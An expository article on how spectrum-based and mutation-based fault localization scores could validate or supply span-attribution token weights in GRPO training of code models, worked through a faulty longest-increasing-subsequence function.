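# Automated fault localization as a check on span attribution in code reinforcement learning

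## What fault localization and span attribution do

Fault localization is the part of debugging that finds where a bug is in a program. Automatic methods run the program's tests and give each line a suspiciousness score, which estimates how likely that line is to contain the bug. Span attribution is a newer task in training language models to write code. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a program, tests grade the program as a whole, and training then adjusts the model to make better programs more likely. Span attribution identifies which spans of the program (contiguous stretches of text, such as an expression, a line or a block of edited lines) earned the reward or caused the failure, so that the adjustment can apply mainly to those spans.

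A short Python function can illustrate both. It is slightly adapted from a case study in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026), the paper that introduced EGCA, a training method that penalises the first point where a faulty program's execution departs from a correct one's. The function should return the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list, which is the most numbers one can pick from left to right so that each is larger than the last. For [1, 3, 3, 5], the correct answer is 3, because one can pick 1, 3 and 5.

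```python
def longest_increasing_subsequence(nums):
    if not nums: return 0                      # L1
    n = len(nums)                              # L2
    dp = [1] * n                               # L3
    for i in range(1, n):                      # L4
        for j in range(i):                     # L5
            if nums[i] >= nums[j]:             # L6  should be >
                dp[i] = max(dp[i], dp[j] + 1)  # L7
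    return max(dp)                             # L8
```

The list `dp` holds, for each position, the length of the longest such subsequence that ends there. Every entry starts at 1. The two loops compare each number with all the earlier ones, and when the later number is larger, L7 extends the subsequence. L6 gets the comparison wrong: "greater or equal" lets a number follow its own equal. Five tests give these results:

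| Input | Expected | Returned | Result | Lines executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | 0 | 0 | pass | L1 |
| [5] | 1 | 1 | pass | L1–L4, L8 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 3 | 3 | pass | L1–L8 |
| [3, 2, 1] | 1 | 1 | pass | L1–L6, L8 |
| [1, 3, 3, 5] | 3 | 4 | fail | L1–L8 |

### Faults, failures and what tests record

The comparison in L6 is the fault, and the returned 4 is the failure. The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) follows an IEEE standard in defining a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program, and a failure as the program's inability to do what its requirements ask. A fault leads to a failure through a wrong value in the program's memory. The standard calls this an "error", but Zeller, in the debugging lecture slides *How Failures Come to be*, prefers "infection" because the wrong value spreads.

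On [1, 3, 3, 5], the error spreads in only a few steps. The first two comparisons are each between a 3 and the 1, and the code handles them correctly. The third, at i = 2 and j = 1, compares the second 3 with the first. L6 accepts the pair, and L7 writes 3 into `dp[2]`, which should be 2. When the loop reaches the 5, it uses that value to write 4 into `dp[3]`. L8 correctly returns the largest entry in `dp`, but `dp` is already wrong, so someone who inspected only the line that returned the bad number would find no fault there.

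The chain can also stop early, so executing a fault does not guarantee a failure. The inputs [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1] both execute L6, but neither contains equal numbers, so the wrong operator gives the same answers as the right one and there is no infection. On [1, 2, 0, 0] there is an infection, because the last entry of `dp` becomes 2 instead of 1, but the function still returns the correct 2 because the pair 1, 2 already has that length.

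De Souza and colleagues note that faults can come from missing code for a condition the programmer did not foresee. If L1 were missing, for example, an empty list would crash L8, because Python cannot take the maximum of an empty sequence, and none of the remaining lines would contain the mistake. Fault localization also covers only the first of debugging's two steps, locating the fault and fixing it. A method that ranks L6 first does not show what should replace it.

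The evidence for all of this comes from tests, each of which pairs an input with the result the program should give. A test suite is a collection of tests, and it can't reveal errors on inputs it doesn't include. Without the fifth test, for example, the function above would appear correct. Weak suites are a known problem in practice. *CodeMidas* (2026), which builds training environments for coding agents, cites earlier work in which larger suites exposed wrong programs that the original suites had accepted. It also cites work that found incorrect patches among those accepted by the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

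A test run can show which code was executed as well as whether the tests passed. *Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019) defines code coverage as the degree to which a test suite exercises a system. Google was computing it for a billion lines of code a day. Engineers usually read coverage as a percentage that shows how thorough the testing was, but fault localization needs the underlying record of which test executed which line. Coverage.py, a tool for Python, records executed lines with a trace function that the interpreter calls for every line it executes. The function notes the file and line number. Coverage.py then compares these notes with the compiled program's line table to find lines that could have run but did not. By default the record combines all tests, but a setting described on Coverage.py's *Measurement contexts* page keeps a separate record for each test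 function.

The last column of the table above is a record of this kind. Spectrum-based fault localization, the most common family of methods, uses a formula to score each line from such records. A line's score rises when failing tests execute it and falls when passing tests do. Line coverage omits the values of variables and how often each line ran, so the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [1, 3, 3, 5] leave identical records even though one passes and the other fails.

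### How a model learns from test results

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as `nums` or `>=`. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the sampling procedure draws one. In reinforcement learning the model is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a prompt $x$ the policy produces a program $y$ of $T$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The program then receives a reward $R(y)$ based on tests, commonly 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

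Training should raise the average reward, but one cannot differentiate a test suite to learn which way to move $\theta$. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating the probabilities of the sampled tokens instead:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes token $t$ more likely in its context, and the reward determines how far to move in that direction. Estimating the gradient requires only sampled programs and their test results.

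Raw rewards give a noisy estimate of the gradient. With rewards of 0 and 1, a failing program contributes nothing, and a passing one raises the probability of its tokens by the same amount whether the task was trivial or nearly impossible. Subtracting a baseline, the expected reward for the prompt, removes much of this noise. It leaves the average update unchanged because probabilities sum to one, which makes the baseline's contribution to the gradient average to zero. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse the program did than expected.

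Older methods train a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. The full objective also limits the size of each step and penalises drift away from a reference model. Many later variants drop the division by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that the standard deviation is small in a group that splits seven to one, so dividing by it inflates the advantages on prompts that the model has almost settled. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and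 DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the change to a variant called Dr. GRPO, which also removes a correction for length. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the plain difference from the mean to Xiaomi models of up to 1.02 trillion parameters, with a reward of 1 or 0 from the tests.

Suppose the model samples eight programs for the subsequence task. Six pass all five tests and two fail, including the function above. The mean reward is 0.75, so each passing program has an advantage of +0.25 and each failing one has −0.75. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

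The −0.75 then goes to every token of the faulty function. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this. The reward arrives once, at the end, and the baseline is the same for the whole group, so nothing in the formula depends on the token's position. The correct empty check in L1 therefore gets the same penalty as the faulty `>=` in L6.

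The harm this does depends on how much text the samples share. Suppose all eight programs are identical up to the operator in L6, and the second failing program has the same bug. Each shared token then has the same gradient in every program, weighted by +0.25 six times and −0.75 twice, so the total is zero. The first net effect falls on the operator, where `>` gains and `>=` loses. GRPO has then located the fault by comparing samples, without any attribution. Real samples usually differ more, in their variable names or choice of algorithm, and correct code in a failing program then takes a penalty that nothing else in the group offsets. Such penalties average out over enough samples, but in any single update they are noise, and the noise grows with output length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey that counts 69 papers on the problem since January 2024, describes uniform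 credit as a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. A coding agent's run can exceed 100,000 tokens, and one wrong tool call on the third turn then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

The form of the reward also matters. Kumar and colleagues score a program by the fraction of tests it passes, which would give the faulty function a reward of 0.8. If the group's mean reward is 0.5, the function's advantage is +0.3, and the update makes all of its tokens more likely, including the wrong operator.

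### Token weights

To treat tokens differently, one multiplies the advantage by a weight for each:

$$a_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\, A_i, \qquad \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} w_{i,t} = 1$$

Token $t$ of program $i$ now receives $w_{i,t}$ times the advantage, and the condition on the right keeps the program's total the same. Setting every weight to 1 gives GRPO. Span attribution means choosing these weights, usually with the same weight for every token in a span.

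If the faulty function has 100 tokens and L6 accounts for 10 of them, putting all the blame on L6 means giving those 10 tokens a weight of 10 each and the other 90 a weight of 0. Each token of L6 then receives −7.5 instead of −0.75, and every other token receives 0. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, explains that a positive multiplier makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it unchanged. A softer choice would be a weight of 5.5 on each token of L6 and 0.5 on each of the others. Kumar and colleagues scale their weights to sum to 1, so a uniform weight is $1/T$, but the proportions between tokens are the same.

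Non-negative weights of this kind cannot change the sign of the advantage, so in the case of the +0.3 advantage, accurately blaming L6 would reinforce the bug ten times as strongly. They also have no effect when the advantage is zero, which happens whenever all the programs in a group score the same. If all eight samples fail every test, for example, locating each fault exactly does not change the update.

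Recent systems choose the weights in different ways. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), the training environment looks for requirements that a program fails to meet, picks out the code fragments likely to be responsible, and adds related code such as enclosing functions and the places that read or write the same state. It then maps both sets of code to tokens and builds the weights from them. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records which JavaScript functions run when an action on a web page works, and gives their tokens a larger share of a positive advantage and a smaller share of a negative one. *BoostAPR* (2026), on program repair, trains a model (a learned attributor) to divide the reward among the lines of a patch. According to the paper's analysis, if only 20 of a patch's 100 tokens are actual edits,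 a perfect allocator would cut the variance of the update fivefold, but a learned attributor can be wrong.

### Where the two tasks meet

One can convert a fault localizer's scores into token weights by giving each token the suspiciousness score of its line and rescaling so that the average weight is 1. One can also use a learned attributor's token weights to rank the lines of a program, then check that ranking against a known fault.

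Credit and fault can still differ, because credit depends on what the model would otherwise have written, while a fault is a property of the program alone. Zhang defines the credit of a piece of output as the difference in expected reward between continuing with the piece the model actually wrote and continuing with an alternative, both from the situation just before the piece. For the operator in L6 the difference is large, because `>` turns a failing program into a passing one. For L2 it is about zero, since most alternatives the model might write there would do the same job. Credit and fault therefore coincide in this example. Zhang treats a learned judge as only a stand-in for this difference until someone has calibrated it against actual reruns.

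Fault localizers rerun programs and need no training to do it, so they are a natural candidate for the check. Can fault localization validate a learned attributor's judgements? Could it replace the attributor and supply the weights itself? What does the model learn when the weights emphasize the wrong code?

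## How coverage is turned into suspicion

The "spectrum" in spectrum-based fault localization is the test suite's coverage record. According to de Souza and colleagues, Collofello and Cousins were the first to search for faults with such records, by comparing the paths of passing tests with the path of one failing test. In the early 2000s, Tarantula displayed source code with each line coloured by its suspiciousness. The approach is still common in automated program repair, as *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) notes, because a repair system has to decide where to try edits.

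### Four counts and three formulas

The procedure reduces the test results and the coverage record to four counts for each line. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations*, define them as follows:

- $e_f$: failing tests that execute the line
- $e_p$: passing tests that execute the line
- $n_f$: failing tests that do not execute the line
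- $n_p$: passing tests that do not execute the line

The suite has $F = e_f + n_f$ failing tests and $P = e_p + n_p$ passing tests. These totals are the same for every line, so a line's $e_f$ and $e_p$ determine its $n_f$ and $n_p$. A formula computes each line's suspiciousness score from these counts, without using the text of the code, and sorting the lines by score gives the ranking.

Three formulas are especially common:

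$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{e_f/F}{e_f/F + e_p/P} \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{e_f}{\sqrt{F\,(e_f + e_p)}} \qquad \text{DStar} = \frac{e_f^{\,2}}{e_p + n_f}$$

Tarantula scores a line of code by comparing the share of failing tests that execute it with the share of passing tests that do. The score is 0.5 when the two shares are equal. It is 1 when at least one failing test and no passing test executes the line, even if every other failing test misses it.

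The Ochiai score, borrowed from zoology, is the square root of the product of two shares: the share of failing tests that execute the line, and the share of tests executing the line that fail. Both shares must be high for the score to be high, so a line scores lower if many failing tests don't execute it.

DStar raises $e_f$, the number of failing tests that execute a line, to an adjustable exponent, which is the star in its name. It then divides the result by the evidence against the line, which is the number of passing tests that execute it plus the number of failing tests that do not. Zou and colleagues set the exponent to 2, as does *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023). The score has no upper limit, and an implementation has to treat a zero denominator as the highest possible score.

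The formulas can rank the same lines very differently. Suppose that 10 tests fail and 100 pass. One failing test and no passing tests execute line A, while all 10 failing tests and one passing test execute line B. Tarantula scores A slightly higher, at 1.00 against 0.99 for B. Ochiai scores B much higher, at 0.95 against 0.32 for A, and so does DStar, at 100 against 0.11.

### Scoring the subsequence function

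In the subsequence function, the fault is the `>=` in L6, and one of the five tests fails. That test executes all eight lines, so $e_f$ is 1 and $n_f$ is 0 throughout. Only the number of passing tests differs. For L6 it is two, because [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1] both get as far as the comparison, and the Ochiai score is therefore $1/\sqrt{1 \times (1+2)} \approx 0.58$. The full results are:

| Lines | $e_f$ | $e_p$ | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar | Rank |
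|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1 |
| L5, L6 (fault) | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 2–3 |
| L2, L3, L4, L8 | 1 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 4–7 |
| L1 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 8 |

All three formulas rank L7 as the most suspicious line, although it is correct. L7 runs only when the comparison in L6 succeeds. The descending list [3, 2, 1] executes L6 but never L7, and because that test passes, it lowers L6's suspicion score but not L7's.

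The agreement between the formulas is not extra evidence against L7. With a single failing test, every line the test executes has $e_f = 1$, and all three scores fall as $e_p$ rises, so the rankings have to match. Bugs with only one failing test are common, making up 72% of 310 real Python bugs in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (Smytzek and Zeller, 2026).

In those cases the method picks the line that the fewest passing tests reached, among the lines the failing test executed. Sometimes that is the right choice. The smallest program in Smytzek and Zeller's collection finds the median of three numbers, and its fault is a wrong assignment in a branch that only one of the five passing tests enters. Tarantula gives that assignment a suspicion score of 0.83 and the next-highest line 0.71. In the subsequence function, though, the line that the fewest passing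 tests reached is one step after the fault, where the fault takes effect.

### Why better tests cannot put the fault first

No test suite, however large, can correct the ranking of L6 and L7. The wrong operator changes the result only when it accepts a pair of equal numbers, and the program then executes L7. Every failing test therefore executes L7. Every test that executes L7 has also executed L6, so at least as many passing tests execute L6 as L7. Any formula in which passing tests lower a score, or leave it unchanged, must rank L7 level with L6 or above it.

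Adding the failing input [2, 2], for which the function returns 2 instead of 1, raises the Ochiai score of L7 to 0.82 and that of L6 to 0.71 but leaves the order unchanged. Extra failing tests help when they take different paths through the program, as *Isolating Compiler Faults via Multiple Pairs of Adversarial Compilation Configurations* (2025) also stresses, but [2, 2] executes the same lines as [1, 3, 3, 5].

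*Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (Callaghan and Fischer, 2023) gives a similar example with 26 tests. The program counts the letters and digits in a string, and a control-flow fault makes a correct line run when it should not. Only three tests execute that line and all three fail, so Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar all rank it first. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) attributes such mistakes to the fact that coverage scores measure association with failure, while a person debugging a program wants to know the cause.

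#### Coincidental correctness

The tests [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1] are coincidentally correct, meaning that they execute the fault and still pass. They are reasonable tests, but they lower the faulty line's score. Without [3, 2, 1], L6 would have an Ochiai score of 0.71 and tie with L5 and L7. If both tests were removed, the three lines would tie at 1.00. L6 can do no better than a three-way tie under any suite, so random tie-breaking gives it at most a one-in-three chance of ranking first.

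Coincidental correctness matters less when no other statement scores close to the faulty one. *Doric* (Landsberg and Barr, 2018) uses a short C program meant to find the smallest and largest of three numbers. A line that should update the smallest updates the largest instead, and the program fails if the smallest ends up above the largest. Three failing tests and no passing test execute the faulty assignment, so its Ochiai score is 1.00. Adding the input (2, 1, 0), which executes the fault but passes because a later line lowers the smallest number to 0, reduces the score to 0.87. This is still well above the scores of the other three assignments, the highest of which is 0.41.

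#### Ties

L5 and L6 tie for a different reason. Whenever L5 runs, its inner loop has at least one earlier number to compare, so L6 runs too. Callaghan and Fischer call program elements with identical coverage an ambiguity group. No formula can separate them, because they all have the same counts. If one fault lies in a tie of $n$ lines, someone who inspects them in random order checks an average of $(n-1)/2$ correct lines before reaching it.

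In *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), the size of the tie was the strongest predictor of whether a fault could be localized, with a correlation of 0.56. Breaking ties by the program's dependency structure added only one percentage point to the share of faults that Ochiai ranked first. *Method Calls Frequency-Based Tie-Breaking Strategy For Software Fault Localization* (2021) instead uses the frequency of method calls, which can separate elements that tie on coverage but is not part of the four counts.

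### Missing code and multiple faults

An omission fault leaves no faulty line to rank. Suppose L6 is correct but the empty check in L1 is missing, so the empty list crashes L8 and the other tests pass. L2, L3, L4 and L8, all of them correct, tie for first place with an Ochiai score of 0.45, and the remaining lines score 0. L2 is next to where the check belongs, but it has the same score as L8, at the other end of the function. If a language model wrote the code, the omission can be located at the token the model wrote where the check should have started, but coverage can't identify that token.

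Several faults in one program cause another problem, because each adds failing tests that lower the others' scores. Suppose that L1 is present but returns 1 for an empty list, and L6 still has the wrong operator. Two tests now fail, and the empty-list test executes only L1. Its failure is evidence against L1, but it also lowers the Ochiai score of L6 from 0.58 to 0.41, because only one of the two failing tests executes L6. L6 falls from joint second to joint third, behind L1 at 0.63 and L7 at 0.50. Callaghan and Fischer use the term "fault masking" for this effect, in which one fault makes another harder to find.

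Here the formulas no longer all give the same ranking. DStar produces the same order as Ochiai, but Tarantula puts L7 first with 0.60 and L1 second with 0.50. In Callaghan and Fischer's example, which has three faults, someone following Tarantula's ranking would inspect an average of 1.5 correct lines before finding the last fault, compared with 6.5 for Ochiai and 8 for DStar. Ochiai and DStar give a lower score to a line that many failing tests don't run, and when a program has several faults, a test can fail because of one without running the others.

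Callaghan and Fischer's remedy, FLITSR, repeatedly takes the top-ranked line, removes the failing tests that execute it, and ranks the lines again. Once the failures caused by one fault are gone, the next fault should rise in the ranking. This works less well when the faults share most of their coverage. In the two-fault subsequence function, Ochiai ranks L1 first. Both failing tests execute L1, so removing them leaves no failing tests with which to find L6.

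Faults can also interact while the program runs. Navaratnarajah and colleagues list cases in which either of two faults would cause the failure on its own, one fault causes it before another takes effect, or later code hides a fault's effect. They argue that associations between coverage and failure cannot reliably distinguish these cases.

### Which formula is best?

Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas, and for a long time they compared them only by experiment. The formulas can also be compared theoretically, assuming that the program has exactly one fault, the fault is not an omission, the program behaves the same way whenever it receives the same input, and the test suite has at least one passing and one failing test.

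Under these assumptions, every failing test must execute the fault, so a line that even one failing test misses cannot be the fault. In the earlier comparison, nine tests failed without executing line A, so it could not be the only fault, but Tarantula ranked it first. Landsberg and Barr call a formula single-fault optimal if it always ranks the lines that every failing test executes above the rest. Ochiai and DStar do not meet this condition either. For example, if 10 tests fail and 90 pass, Ochiai gives a score of 0.32 to a fault that every test executes and 0.95 to a correct line that nine failing tests and no passing tests execute.

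The formula called Naish2 does meet it:

$$\text{Naish2} = e_f - \frac{e_p}{P+1}$$

The fraction is always below 1, so one additional failing test outweighs any number of passing ones. Passing tests only affect the order among lines with the same $e_f$.

*No Pot of Gold at the End of Program Spectrum Rainbow* (Yoo, Xie and colleagues, 2014) calls one formula better than another if it ranks the fault at least as high for every program, every possible faulty line and every test suite. Earlier work had used this definition to compare 30 formulas. It found that many always rank the fault in the same place as each other, and that no other formula in the set could beat two of the groups. One of these groups contains Naish2 and Naish1, which takes the lines that every failing test executes and ranks them higher the fewer passing tests execute them. GP13, which a computer search produced, also belongs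 to this group. The other group includes Binary, which gives a line a score of 1 if every failing test executes it and 0 otherwise.

Yoo and colleagues extended the analysis to every possible formula and proved that a formula is unbeatable in this sense exactly when it ranks the lines that every failing test executes above all other lines. None of the unbeatable formulas is best, because these formulas can order the top lines differently and the fault may lie anywhere in that order, since any number of passing tests may execute it. For any two formulas that order the top lines differently, Yoo and colleagues showed how to construct one program and test suite on which the first wins and another on which the second does. A formula better than all others would have to agree with both Naish1 and Binary, which is impossible.

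The subsequence function illustrates the difficulty. If L6 is corrected to use `>` but L8 is changed to return `dp[-1]`, the last entry, instead of the largest, the fault moves from L6 to L8. The test [1, 2, 0] replaces the original failing test. It executes all eight lines, and the function returns 1 instead of 2. The other four tests still pass, and the coverage table is identical to the original. A formula uses only this table, so it ranks the lines the same way for both programs. Naish1 puts L6 in second or third place and L8 between fourth and seventh. Binary ties all eight lines, for an average position of 4.5, which is worse than Naish1 for the fault in L6 and better for the fault in L8.

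A probability model makes the assumption behind Naish1 explicit. Suppose that each line is equally likely to be the only fault, and that a test that executes the fault fails with probability $p$. If a given line is the fault, the probability of the observed results is

$$p^{F}(1-p)^{e_p}$$

provided that every failing test executes the line, and zero otherwise. For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, ranking by this probability gives the Naish1 order. As $p$ approaches 0, passing tests stop carrying any information and the ranking becomes that of Binary. *A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging* (2022) recovers both formulas from the single-fault assumptions in this way. With $p = 0.5$, the model gives L7 a 32% chance of being the fault in the original function, L5 and L6 16% each, L2, L3, L4 and L8 8% each, and L1 4%. But the wrong operator in L6 can cause a failure only when the input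 contains equal numbers, so for that fault $p$ is small on ordinary test inputs, and two passing tests are weak evidence of its innocence.

These results compare formulas over all conceivable programs, so one formula may still do better than another on the bugs that programmers actually make. They also consider only how the formulas rank lines, not how far apart the scores are. Yoo and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which the repair program GenProg found more patches with Jaccard, another formula, than with Naish2, although Naish2 is provably at least as good at ranking. GenProg uses the scores as probabilities of editing each line, so the gaps between them matter, and Jaccard can leave a large gap between the faulty line and the others where Naish2 leaves a tiny one.

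### What coverage can show in a short function

The size of the gaps between scores also matters for token weights. If the lines of the subsequence function had equal numbers of tokens, rescaling the Ochiai scores to an average of 1 would give L7 a weight of 1.31 and L6 a weight of 1.07. With the advantage of −0.75 from the earlier example, each token of L6 would receive −0.80, close to GRPO's uniform −0.75. DStar ranks the lines identically but weights them less uniformly, giving L7 2.23 and L6 1.12. Most of the extra penalty goes to L7, which is correct.

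Short functions often have few distinct coverage patterns. For lists of numbers, the eight lines of this function form only four groups: L1; L2, L3, L4 and L8; L5 and L6; and L7. A larger test suite may not separate even these groups. Any list in which some number is larger than an earlier one executes every line, so a suite of 100 such lists would give all eight lines the same counts. If 10 of the tests failed, every line would have an Ochiai score of 0.32. After rescaling, every weight would be 1, and the result would be the same as GRPO.

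A program that fails every test causes the same problem. With no passing tests, Ochiai gives a score of 1 to every line that all the tests execute, and Tarantula's passing rate is undefined. Coverage is more informative for a program with many separate branches or functions, because a failing test then leaves much of the code unexecuted, and under the single-fault assumption that code can't contain the fault.

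Recording more than coverage could help in principle. Smytzek and Zeller record seventeen kinds of execution feature, including which branches a run took, relations between pairs of values, and the lengths of strings and lists. In the subsequence function, recording that `nums[i]` equals `nums[j]` at L6 would separate the failing test from the four passing ones and point to the faulty comparison. But the failing input, [1, 3, 3, 5], is also the only one with four numbers, so the length of the list separates the tests just as well and points elsewhere. Smytzek and Zeller found this ambiguity in real programs. When they weighted the scores by features learned from each bug's own tests, the rankings barely improved. A test with another four-element list, such as [1, 2, 3, 4], would rule out length as an explanation, and changing `>=` to `>` and rerunning the tests would check the comparison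 directly.

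## How small program changes are used to find a fault

Mutation-based fault localization makes many small changes to a program, such as changing `>=` to `>`, and reruns the tests after each one, without knowing in advance where the fault is. Each changed copy is a mutant, and the rules that produce the changes are mutation operators. Mutants were first used to judge test suites, by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests detect. Fault localization makes the same changes to a program that is already faulty, so a change may also undo the fault's effects.

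### From mutants to scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the tests on the original program, and keep as candidates only the lines that at least one failing test executes.
2. Apply the mutation operators to each candidate line, making one change per mutant.
3. Run the tests on every mutant and compare the results with the original's. A test "kills" a mutant if its result differs.
4. Score each mutant by the tests that kill it, then combine the scores of a line's mutants into one score for the line.

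*Assessing and Comparing Mutation-based Fault Localization Techniques* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and Le Traon, 2016) used a tool that makes typical small changes to a program. It replaces arithmetic, comparison, logical and bitwise operators, changes integer constants, negates conditions and deletes statements. Changes this small make sense if programmers usually write nearly correct code, so that a small edit would fix a real fault. Some evidence suggests that the changed programs, called mutants, resemble real faults in how tests detect them. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) found in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* that the detection of mutants correlates with the detection of real faults, independently of coverage.

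For the subsequence function, suppose the operators replace a comparison with each of the other five, swap plus and minus, and raise or lower an integer constant by 1. They produce 14 mutants. On the failing input, [1, 3, 3, 5], the original function returns 4 instead of 3.

| Line | Change | Result for [1, 3, 3, 5] | Passing tests that break | Metallaxis | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | `0` to `1` or `-1` (two mutants) | 4 | [] | 0 | −0.22 |
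| L3 | `1` to `0` | 3 (passes) | [5], [1, 2, 3], [3, 2, 1] | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| L3 | `1` to `2` | 5 | [5], [1, 2, 3], [3, 2, 1] | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| L4 | `1` to `0` | 4 | none | – | – |
| L4 | `1` to `2` | 3 (passes) | [1, 2, 3] | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| L6 | `>=` to `>` | 3 (passes) | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L6 | `>=` to `!=` | 3 (passes) | [3, 2, 1] | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| L6 | `>=` to `==` | 2 | [1, 2, 3] | 0.71 | −0.22 |
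| L6 | `>=` to `<=` | 2 | [1, 2, 3], [3, 2, 1] | 0.58 | −0.44 |
| L6 | `>=` to `<` | 1 | [1, 2, 3], [3, 2, 1] | 0.58 | −0.44 |
| L7 | `+` to `-`, or `1` to `0` (two mutants) | 1 | [1, 2, 3] | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| L7 | `1` to `2` | 7 | [1, 2, 3] | 0.71 | −0.22 |

L2, L5 and L8 contain nothing that these operators can change. The last two columns hold the scores from the two best-known methods.

### Metallaxis: which tests notice the change

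Metallaxis applies the Ochiai formula to kills instead of executions. If $k_f$ failing tests and $k_p$ passing tests kill a mutant $m$, and the suite has $F$ failing tests, then

$$\text{Metallaxis}(m) = \frac{k_f}{\sqrt{F\,(k_f + k_p)}}$$

Each line's score is the highest score among its mutants. A failing test kills a mutant if the mutation changes the test's output at all, even from one wrong answer to another.

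In *Metallaxis-FL*, Papadakis and Le Traon reason that the same tests tend to kill mutants of the same statement. A fault is like an accidental mutant, so the tests that fail because of it should also kill deliberate mutants of the same line. The `>` mutant fits this reasoning well because it behaves differently from the original only when two numbers are equal, which is also the only time the fault has any effect. Only the failing test kills it, so L6 scores $1/\sqrt{1 \times 1} = 1.00$. Changing plus to minus on L7 stops every subsequence from growing, which changes the failing test's output and makes the [1, 2, 3] test fail, so L7 scores $1/\sqrt{1 \times 2} \approx 0.71$.

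Metallaxis therefore ranks L6 above L7, which coverage could not do with any test suite. The coincidentally correct tests, [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1], do not lower the score of the `>` mutant because it changes neither result. Papadakis and Le Traon attribute most of the method's advantage to counting a change only when it reaches the output, so a fault can score highly even if many passing tests execute it.

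The result also depends on Metallaxis scoring each line by its highest-scoring mutant. If it averaged the mutants' scores instead, L6 would lead L7 by less than 0.01, because most of the wrong replacements for `>=` also affect passing tests.

These scores give more concentrated token weights than coverage does. If every line had the same number of tokens and lines without mutants scored 0, L6 would have a weight of 2.75, compared with 1.07 from Ochiai on coverage. But L4 and L7 would each have 1.94 and L3 would have 1.37, so about two thirds of the penalty would still fall on correct lines. L2, L5 and L8 would receive no penalty only because the operators had nothing to change there.

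### MUSE: which changes repair and which break

MUSE uses only the pass or fail results of tests. Moon, Kim and colleagues based it on two conjectures in *Ask the Mutants*. The first is that changing a faulty statement is more likely to make failing tests pass than changing a correct one, since a repair usually has to change the faulty statement. The second is that changing a correct statement is more likely to break passing tests, since it adds a second fault.

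Let $r_m$ be the number of failing tests that pass on mutant $m$, and $b_m$ the number of passing tests that fail on it. With $M_s$ for the mutants of line $s$ that change at least one test result, the score is

$$\text{MUSE}(s) = \frac{1}{|M_s|}\sum_{m \in M_s}\left(\frac{r_m}{F} - \alpha\,\frac{b_m}{P}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_m r_m / F}{\sum_m b_m / P}$$

where the sums in $\alpha$ run over all the program's mutants. The weight is needed because breaking a program is easier than repairing it. It makes the two terms equal on average, so a positive score means that changes to the line repair more, relative to what they break, than changes elsewhere.

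Moon and colleagues tested the conjectures on 14 faulty versions of five C programs. On average, a change to the faulty statement made 12.9 failing tests pass and broke 12 passing tests, while a change to a correct statement made 0.7 failing tests pass and broke 67 passing ones. There were exceptions, such as one version of the text editor sed in which no mutant of the faulty statement made any failing test pass.

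In the subsequence function, four mutants repair the failing test, and the mutants break passing tests 18 times in all, so $\alpha = (4/1)/(18/4) \approx 0.89$. The line scores come out as follows, beside those from coverage:

| Line | Coverage (Ochiai) | Metallaxis | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L6 (fault) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| L7 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| L4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| L3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
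| L1 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.22 |

MUSE also ranks L6 above L7, but it puts L4 first, even though L4 has no fault. The mutant responsible for L4's rank starts the outer loop at 2 instead of 1, so the function never extends a subsequence to the second number. On [1, 3, 3, 5], this change lowers the count by one and the faulty comparison raises it by one, so the answer is right by accident. One of L6's mutants is the true repair, but MUSE averages it with four worse changes.

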